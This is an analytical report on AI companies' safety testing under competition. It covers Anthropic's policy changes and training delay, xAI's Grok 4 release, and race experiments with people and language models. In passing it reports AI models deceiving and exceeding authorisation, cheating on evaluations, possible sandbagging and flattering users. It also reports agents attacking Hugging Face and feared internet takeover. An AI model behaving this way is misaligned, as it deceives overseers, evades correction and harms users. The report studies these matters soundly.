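By early 2025 Anthropic was under the same time pressure as its rivals. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the company was rushing to keep up with competitors that February and was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model, without the right safeguards, could help someone create bioweapons. Anthropic concluded that it did not need stricter safeguards and released the model later that month under its ordinary ones. The late warning suggests that safety work continued until just before the launch, as it did with GPT-4o, but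 it also shows that safety staff could take their concerns directly to the chief executive.

### What Anthropic loosened in February 2026

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable.

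Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes what that meant in practice. If a model needed stricter safeguards than the company had ready, staff could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security against theft, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until security was good enough.

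Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the general commitment to hold back. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

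Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

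An appendix on competitors closely matches the neck-and-neck hypothesis. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment for as long as necessary if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

Anthropic also made a second promise, which has no equivalent in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such an AI model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. This promise would therefore oblige Anthropic to be careful even in a close race, unless one of its competitors was reckless. Both promises apply only to AI models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

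For years, Anthropic had been giving itself more room to respond to rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces the changes, which the table lists alongside the company's position in the race.

| Version | Anthropic's position | When a rival's conduct could loosen the rules |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Clearly behind GPT-4 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
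| October 2024 | Close to OpenAI | If a rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Close to OpenAI and Google | No general commitment to pause; delays promised only in the two cases above |

The second version came six months before OpenAI adopted its similar clause. Since 2024, a footnote had more or less allowed Anthropic to release potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. The common criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company is no longer committed to withholding models in that situation, is therefore slightly inaccurate.

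Anthropic's rules were strictest when it was behind and loosest when it was level, the reverse of what the lagging hypothesis predicts. The neck-and-neck hypothesis fits better, but so does a simpler explanation. In 2023, Anthropic's models were far below the thresholds, so a strict promise required nothing of it. By 2026, it was starting to have to keep that promise. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had met its current standard at reasonable cost but that the next ones might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited the research institute RAND, which says that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

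Anthropic also blamed the political climate and ambiguous test results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time it finished. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* gives a different explanation, that AI companies weaken their commitments as profit incentives grow.

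Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. The old policy had also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

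Loosening a rule is not itself corner-cutting, and Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had. But a looser rule makes later corner-cutting harder to identify, because the company can do less without breaking its own rules. In April 2026 Anthropic partly reassured its critics by adding that it might pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but seldom requires it to.

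### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic used that freedom seven months later. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

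Anthropic postponed the start of training, though some headlines described this as a delayed release. The postponement gives staff more time to prepare but does not by itself lengthen the testing window at the end. Anthropic had also taken less noticed steps that are more relevant to testing. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of one model until it had done more testing. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work.

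Anthropic was at or near the front. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a piece critical of Amodei, described the company as winning the race, although Google and Meta were ahead of it on Arena by late November. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly as long as the typical seven-week lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under the neck-and-neck hypothesis, a leader would not voluntarily give up that much time.

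Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks, because it continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. It had released the models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers were not waiting for an overdue product. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement.

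Restraint may have had some commercial value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that many recruits had chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asked them to say so to the companies they had turned down. A company that hires this way can lose staff if it appears careless.

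Amodei's rules for using new models in research give a rough idea of how much rivals still limited the delay he would accept. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that he proposed 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone. Acting alone, Anthropic accepted between about a sixth and a quarter of the wait that its chief executive thought right for the industry. Competition may not explain the whole difference, since the law would apply to later and more dangerous models. But the neck-and-neck hypothesis predicts such a gap, and Anthropic showed one even while it was slowing down.

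A change in race position also does not easily explain the November decision. Anthropic's rivals were about as close in November as they had been in August, when OpenAI held back Astra and Anthropic said it had no need to pause. But Amodei's stated view of the danger had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Even then, he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and left the slowdown itself to agreements among companies and governments.

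He later decided to slow down alone, which fits Stafford and colleagues' finding that even close rivals may wait when the risk is high. OpenAI's delays that summer may have made waiting easier, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

### Grok 4: a release from behind

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with a set of impressive benchmark scores and no report on safety testing. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X, so the company already had a public safety problem.

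In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework for managing severe risks, which covered only future models, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and still had not published the revision when Grok 4 came out.

Researchers at rival companies criticized the launch in unusually blunt terms. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" and said xAI had broken with the practice of other major developers. He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults too, but said they at least tested their models before release and published some findings. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had not published a system card.

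It is less clear whether xAI had also skipped the tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. An anonymous user of the forum LessWrong reported that the model readily gave instructions for making chemical weapons. If that was right, the safeguards were weak as well as undocumented, which is more serious than publishing a report late.

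xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and its revised framework on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The card has results for harmful requests, hacking, biology and honesty, and describes filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons. It does not settle how much of this was in place on 9 July.

The card also shows that a published limit can be lax. Under the new framework, xAI could release a model that lied in less than half of the cases on MASK, a standard honesty test. Grok 4 met this limit, lying in 43 percent of cases.

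Grok 4 was close to the best models on most measures. Artificial Analysis gave it 73 on its general index, compared with 70 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tied for third on Chatbot Arena. METR estimated that it could handle software tasks of about 110 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3, a difference well within the margin of error.

xAI was therefore behind if one counts only the models it had already released, and level or slightly ahead if one counts Grok 4. Supporters of the lagging hypothesis can say that a newcomer skipped steps to catch up, and supporters of the neck-and-neck hypothesis can say that it did so when first place was within reach. Like Stafford and colleagues' cheating runner, xAI was behind but close enough to win.

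xAI's next major release helps a little. On 17 November 2025 it launched Grok 4.1, which went to the top of the Arena ranking for about a day, until Gemini 3 Pro passed it. This time xAI published a model card at launch. That would fit a gambler that becomes more careful after catching up, but a company that has written one card can also write the next more easily. And the new model did slightly worse on honesty, at up to 49 percent, just inside xAI's limit.

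### Policy and leadership

Whether a developer is behind its rivals or level with them does not by itself determine what it does. When Anthropic was behind, it held back a chatbot and then published the industry's first policy of its kind. Two years later, xAI came from behind and released a leading model without a safety report. Within ten months of 2026, Anthropic both dropped its commitment to pause and delayed a training run, with close rivals throughout.

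Differences in company policy explain part of this. Anthropic wrote that it had built better filters against weapons-related requests because it could not otherwise meet the standard in its own policy. xAI had no finished framework in July 2025, so no rule of its own prevented the launch. But a policy restrains a company only while its leaders keep it in place. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The February revision shows that a company can change its rules before they become a burden.

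Leadership therefore seems to be the deeper cause, but leaders' statements about danger are a poor way to judge it. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. Amodei warned about races to the bottom for years while his company helped set the pace of AI development. What leaders were willing to give up is better evidence. By that measure Anthropic's record is better than xAI's, though it made its clearest sacrifice when its business was strong.

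Inexperience cannot explain xAI's conduct, because Anthropic was about as young in 2022 as xAI was in 2025. But the two companies are hard to compare directly, because the race had changed. Anthropic held Claude back when no company had yet made a fortune from a chatbot, whereas xAI was chasing at least three strong competitors in an established market. If Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about the effect of having more rivals, a cautious newcomer would have found it harder to wait in 2025 than Anthropic did in 2022.

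## Experiments with people and AI agents in a simulated race

Anthropic and xAI differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of race position. An experiment can put everyone in the same race under the same rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one run online with participants recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The data support the lagging hypothesis only weakly, despite the paper's title, and participants responded more clearly to what their rival had just done.

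### The rules of the race

Each participant represented a technology company and raced against one stranger. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned units worth two pence each, and the number of units depended on what the rival chose.

| Own choice | Units earned if the rival chose Safe | Units earned if the rival chose Unsafe |
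|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Within a round, choosing Unsafe therefore earned a company more whatever its rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, or £2, and tied companies split the prize.

The cost of playing Unsafe came at the end. A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race, with probability

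$$q = p_{\max}\,\frac{n_U}{T}$$

where $n_U$ is the number of times it chose Unsafe, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $p_{\max}$ is the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the participant's group. Companies that tied faced the same risk, but a loser faced none.

In an example five-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, Company A plays Unsafe twice and then Safe three times. Company B plays Safe, then Unsafe, then Safe three times. A earns 2.4 units in the first round and B earns 0.6. Both earn 2 in the second round and 1 in each of the last three. A finishes on 6 steps with 7.4 units, and B on 5.5 steps with 5.6 units. The 100-unit prize brings A's total to 107.4 units, but because A played Unsafe in two of the five rounds, it has a 24 percent chance of losing everything. Its average payoff is therefore 81.6 units.

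If B had played Unsafe in the last two rounds, it would have reached 6.5 steps and won. Its risk of a setback would have been 36 percent and its average payoff 69.4 units, compared with the 5.6 it got for losing. A difference of half a step can decide who gets the whole prize, so the race is close to winner-takes-all, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

A race under these rules lasts nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, two companies that always played Safe would average 59 units each. Two that always played Unsafe would average 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. At the two higher risk levels, both companies do far better if they both stay Safe, but either can then win the race by playing Unsafe once while the other stays Safe.

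### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

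The researchers then looked for other patterns with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. The strongest predictor was the rival's last move, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). If a participant had just played Safe and otherwise had a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe next, an Unsafe move by the rival raised that chance to about 65 percent.

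Position in the race mattered less. After a round in which both companies played Safe, being one step ahead would lower an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 43 percent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), and being one step behind would raise it to about 57 percent. This is the falling-behind effect in the paper's title. When the researchers left the participant's first-round choice out of the equation, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

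The effect of a lead also depended on the participant's own last move. A previous Unsafe choice added 0.466 to the coefficient (p = 0.011), which more than cancels the −0.296. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of a lead for each way the previous round could have gone. A positive number means that a larger lead went with more Unsafe play.

| Previous round | Effect of each extra step of lead |
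|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 |

A leader that is already playing Unsafe therefore does not necessarily become safer as its lead grows. Participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, so this situation was common. In a simpler equation without these distinctions, the coefficient for a lead was +0.106, which suggests that leaders played Unsafe slightly more often, but this too was not statistically significant. The association is partly mechanical, because companies get ahead by playing Unsafe.

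### Why the falling-behind result is tentative

The finding is exploratory. Researchers who search for patterns after their main predictions have failed will find some by chance, and results like this one, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of an equation, often disappear when somebody repeats the study. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this in their limitations but not in their title.

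They also ran the type of regression they had preregistered, which gives each pair of rivals its own baseline. In that version, neither position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last move (p = 0.057) was significant. The strongest predictor was the participant's own last move, and people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to play it again. Even the evidence that participants responded to their rivals is therefore weaker than the main analysis suggests.

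Another problem is that only winners and companies that tied could suffer a setback, so a participant who was sure to lose could play Unsafe for the extra units at no risk. Participants who were behind may have done this without any hope of catching up. An AI company that is far behind still faces a risk, because a dangerous model can harm its users and its reputation.

A careless winner lost only its own earnings, so the design also leaves out the shared disaster that appears in most race models and that most worries people about an AI race.

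The researchers also did not vary the competition. Every participant had one rival and played for the same prize. Nobody developed the technology alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from racing and how much from the higher pay.

The main difficulty in studying the effect of race position is that a company one step ahead is both in the lead and close to its rival. A company could gain at most half a step on its rival per round, so few pairs can have drifted far apart. The regression treats the lead as a single number, negative for a company that is behind and positive for one that is ahead, so it can only estimate an effect that rises or falls along the whole scale. The neck-and-neck hypothesis predicts a peak when the companies are level, which this regression cannot detect.

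### Matching a rival's conduct

The response to the rival's last move is the result most relevant to OpenAI. It suggests a third explanation for corner-cutting, which could be called the matching hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a developer reduces or increases its safety work after its rivals do the same, regardless of who is ahead or by how much.

This hypothesis can explain the clauses on rivals' safeguards that Anthropic adopted in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025, which the other two cannot.

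If companies match each other's caution, two careful companies could stay level for years without either testing less, until one of them (or a third company well behind both) did something careless and the others copied it. Restraint could spread in the same way, as it may have from OpenAI to Anthropic between August and November 2026.

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report is a rough test. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, after nine outside organisations had tested it. OpenAI must have planned much of that work before Grok 4 came out, but there is no report that it then cut the plan back. If OpenAI matches its rivals, it does not match every one of them immediately.

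A developer can match a rival's choices only if it can see them. Participants in the experiment saw each rival's choice and accumulated risk as soon as the round ended. AI companies see one another's release dates, but they learn about safety testing from system cards, which often leave out how long the tests took. If developers match their rivals, they should therefore do so more in the timing of launches than in the number of days they give testers. OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, but a company in a neck-and-neck race would do the same, so the launch is consistent with both hypotheses.

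Copying an opponent's last move is also common in experiments unrelated to technology. Fernández Domingos and Han compare it to tit-for-tat, a strategy that people often use in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Their participants may have brought a general habit of reciprocity to the race rather than developing it there. If so, the habit would still be just as relevant to companies.

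### AI models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues tested language models in the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). The team included Fernández Domingos and Han, so the two studies are not independent. In each round, a model received the rules, the state of the race and the previous choices, and answered with its choice. Ordinary software kept the score. The team collected 60 records of two-player races from each of seven models and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

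They also trained a program to predict each group's next choice from five facts, including the rival's last move and the gap between the companies. They then measured how much the predictions relied on each fact. The table gives the results for people and four of the models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move | Weight of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
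| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did but responded far less to its rival, so two groups can behave alike on average while following different rules. In the human row, the rival's last move again ranks first. But that row comes from the same participants, and the program's predictions for them were right only 54 percent of the time on a measure where guessing gives 50.

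Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. With no extra instructions, GPT-5-nano behaved as the lagging hypothesis predicts, playing Unsafe 20 percent of the time when first or tied for first, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the order reversed, to 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. The team suggests that a model that often plays Unsafe gets ahead by doing so, which leaves more risk-takers in the lead. Neither this experiment nor the human one assigned ranks at random, so neither can separate the effect of being ahead from the behaviour that put a company there.

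Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results don't support the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more rivals lead to more haste, but they are hardly a test of those models because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

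These results are weak evidence about companies. A model in this game has no money, staff or reputation to lose, and its choices depend heavily on how the prompt describes it. Changing the prompt's description of the executive from most to least cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk made almost no difference to their play.

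It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The team gave a comprehension test to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of those about the state of the race after a move. When the team showed that model the consequences of each choice, its Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, even though the game was the same. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the race better, but the team did not give them the test.

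### Separating gap from rank

Research on sport shows that pressure from rivals behind and rivals ahead can be measured separately. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) studied bench-press competitions, where each lifter has three attempts and must choose the next weight within about a minute. Choosing a heavier weight is risky because a failed lift doesn't count. Lifters chose heavier weights when the rival just below could overtake them, and also when the rival just above was within reach. Both results fit the neck-and-neck hypothesis, although a failed lift hurts only the lifter.

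*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) found a different pattern among professionals competing for large rewards, one closer to Stafford and colleagues' cheating runner. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further back took less.

An AI-race experiment could separate the effect of the gap between companies from the effect of their rank by assigning head starts at random, so that the companies' earlier choices could not determine who was ahead. A basic version would need only two sizes of head start, half a step and two steps. If the company behind plays Unsafe and its rival plays Safe, it can take the lead in two rounds from half a step behind and in five rounds from two steps behind. The larger head start is therefore a clear lead, but the company behind can still catch up.

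| Position assigned at random | Neck-and-neck hypothesis | Lagging hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Half a step ahead | More Unsafe play | Normal care |
| Half a step behind | More Unsafe play | Normal care |
| Two steps ahead | Less Unsafe play | Normal care |
| Two steps behind | Less Unsafe play | More Unsafe play |

A third condition, with a four-step head start, would test whether laggards give up. Overcoming that lead would take nine rounds, the average length of a whole race, so Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that laggards would gamble less than when two steps behind.

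To test the matching hypothesis, researchers must also control the rival's last move. They could tell participants that a computer sometimes plays for the rival, and have the computer choose Safe or Unsafe at random. If matching is the main cause, participants should copy that move about equally often in all four positions. Pham and colleagues used a related method with AI models, which they call fixed-state replay. They returned a model to a recorded point in a race and asked for one new choice, which did not affect later rounds. Researchers could also show people such situations one at a time, in random order.

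The payoffs would also need to change. A disaster should wipe out both companies' earnings, and its probability should depend on how the winner behaved, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Playing Unsafe should earn nothing extra within a round, so that its only benefit is speed. Researchers could then measure how often people in a group with no rival play Unsafe.

The experiments should test correlated risks separately. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found that risk-taking in a two-person laboratory contest depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When gambles are correlated in this way, a leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard. AI companies that train similar models in similar ways may face correlated risks, and a leader that cut its testing to protect its lead would appear to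 be matching its rival out of habit.

Finally, the researchers could vary when companies see each other's safety choices. Some pairs would see them immediately, as in the original experiment, and others only several rounds later, much as AI companies wait for one another's system cards. If matching drives behaviour, companies should copy each other less as the delay grows. The effect of a small gap should remain as long as both companies can still see who is ahead.

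## Comparing the cases, and other explanations for shorter testing

The table lists the cases so far and two from 2025, an update to GPT-4o and a delayed open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). Where a slash separates two ranks, the first excludes the model the developer was about to release and the second includes it.

| Date | Developer and model | Rank | Gap | Testing time | Kind of shortening | Reported reason | Strength of source |
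|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic, first Claude | Behind GPT-4, then still secret | Unclear | Held back for about a year | None | To avoid speeding up the race | Company's own account, given later |
| 2022 | Microsoft, Bing test in India | First, if it used GPT-4 | Wide | Unknown | No safety board approval | None | Insiders; Microsoft denies it |
| November 2022 | OpenAI, ChatGPT | First | Wide | Two weeks from order to launch | Perhaps no company-wide review | Fear of being upstaged | Insiders, through the press |
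| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | First | Wide | Six months | None | None | OpenAI's own account |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Level / first | Small | Seven to nine days for the final tests | Fewer days | Google's conference | Anonymous staff; OpenAI admits part |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | Level / first | Small | Six days at METR with the later version | Fewer days | None | Published dates |
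| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Behind / level | Small | About a week at METR | Safety warning days before release | Keeping up with rivals | Press report and METR's dates |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Second / first | Small | Days for some testers, 15 days at METR | Fewer days, earlier checkpoints | Keeping up with rivals | Eight anonymous sources; OpenAI disputes it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Level or first | Small | Not published | Missing test, doubts overruled | Users liked it | OpenAI's admission and many interviews |
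| July 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Behind / level | Small | Unknown | No safety report for six weeks | None | Public record |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight model | Level | Small | Release delayed | None | More safety tests | Altman's announcement |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Level / first | Small | Three weeks at METR | None | None | Published dates |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Second / level | Small | Not published | Fewer outside testers | Google's Gemini 3 | Good on the hurry, none on safety tests |
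| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Level | Small | Not published | Missing safeguards, allegedly | None | Watchdog group; OpenAI disputes it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Level / first | Small | Over 27 days at OpenAI, three at Apollo | Fewer days for outsiders; release delayed | Critical hacking rating | OpenAI's own account |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Level or first | Small | Not published | None; release cancelled | Deception, exceeding authorisation | OpenAI's own account |
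| November 2026 | Anthropic, next model | At or near the front | Small | Start of training delayed six weeks | None | Alignment and security | Company's own account |

### What the hurried releases have in common

Rivals were close in 13 of the 17 cases. Those 13 include GPT-4o and o3, the two releases with the best evidence of hurried testing, but also three delays and a cancellation. OpenAI had a wide lead in three cases. In two of them, the ChatGPT launch was rushed and the Bing test in India probably went ahead without approval. Close rivals were therefore neither necessary for haste nor enough to cause it.

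The GPT-4o and o3 cases are closely similar. Each time, OpenAI's nearest rival was at most a few months behind, testers objected to the schedule, and the company replied that its testing had been adequate. But the pressure had different sources. GPT-4o had a fixed launch day, and its testers were using a new protocol for the first time. Nobody has reported a fixed launch day for o3, and by then the protocol was 16 months old, so inexperience is a weaker excuse. When OpenAI released o3, it also thought its models were close to giving novices real help with biological weapons, which made hurried testing more dangerous.

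### Automation and experience

OpenAI says testing is shorter because software now does much of the work. Experience also shortens testing, because a team that has tested several models already has its questions and tools. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. Models can also review other models' answers. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had caught many cases of cheating and had helped to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

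Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If agents sped up safety testing by the same amount, they and human testers together could do about four weeks of testing in one week.

But running the tests is often quicker than deciding what the results mean. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with better access than it had often been given, including the final checkpoint and the model's raw chain of thought. It still could not settle on a score, and faster computers would not have helped, because the result depended on how cheating was counted. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model could handle tasks of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and the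 higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

Unlike the neck-and-neck hypothesis, the automation explanation predicts that testing time should fall steadily as tools improve, however close rivals are. But METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Automation also doesn't explain why o3's testers complained, since people who could finish the same tests in less time would have had little reason to ask for more time.

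### Smaller and more frequent releases

OpenAI released GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4. DrMBL's *GPT-5.6 Release Preview* counts GPT-5.6 as the sixth major release in the GPT-5 series in ten months, or about one every nine weeks. If each of those six models had three weeks of testing, the total would be 18 weeks in less than a year, compared with six months for GPT-4. Total testing may therefore have fallen much less than testing per model.

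*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to lighter testing when a new model is only a small advance. It proposes three levels of access for external evaluators. At the most basic level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, which may be enough for a minor update. A big jump in ability calls for some access to the model's internal workings, and a still bigger jump calls for full access, including permission to train the model further.

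OpenAI's outside testing in 2025 partly followed the principle that smaller releases need less testing. Nine organisations tested GPT-5, a big release, and two tested GPT-5.2. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered a small step. But o3 exceeded the trend METR had projected, and some testers said they had only days to test it. If release size alone explained shorter testing, a large step like o3 would have had a long test even in a close race.

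When a company justifies each light test by comparing the new model with the previous one, small gains can also add up to a large gap from the last model that outsiders examined thoroughly. METR put Codex-Max's limit at tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. The following June, using its stricter scoring and a newer version of the test, it put GPT-5.6 Sol's at 11.3 hours. That is a fourfold rise, or about twofold if Codex-Max was at the top of METR's range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation of an OpenAI model between the two, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in those seven months.

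### Revenue, user growth and the April 2025 update

A company that needs money or users may hurry even without a close rival. According to Windows Central, one of o3's testers told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI wanted to release models faster because more people wanted them.

The best-documented case of commercial pressure is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, nine days after releasing o3. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The company gave its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation.

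Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some of ChatGPT's users and compared the reactions. People liked the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and said that it felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

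The flattery came from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Users began complaining at once. On Sunday, 27 April, staff changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the March version. Altman himself described that version as too flattering as well, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

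The two accounts differ over how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its expert testers did not explicitly raise flattery as a problem, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the tone team set up a channel to discuss flattery. More importantly, OpenAI admits that it gave more weight to data on what users liked than to the testers' doubts, and calls this "the wrong call".

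More days of the same testing would not have helped much, because OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI was developing its own test, so delaying the release might have allowed it to catch the problem, but neither account mentions a tester who asked for that delay. It is therefore doubtful that the update is a case of corner-cutting, though it is good evidence of what OpenAI valued. The company later promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and to let some volunteers try certain updates before release.

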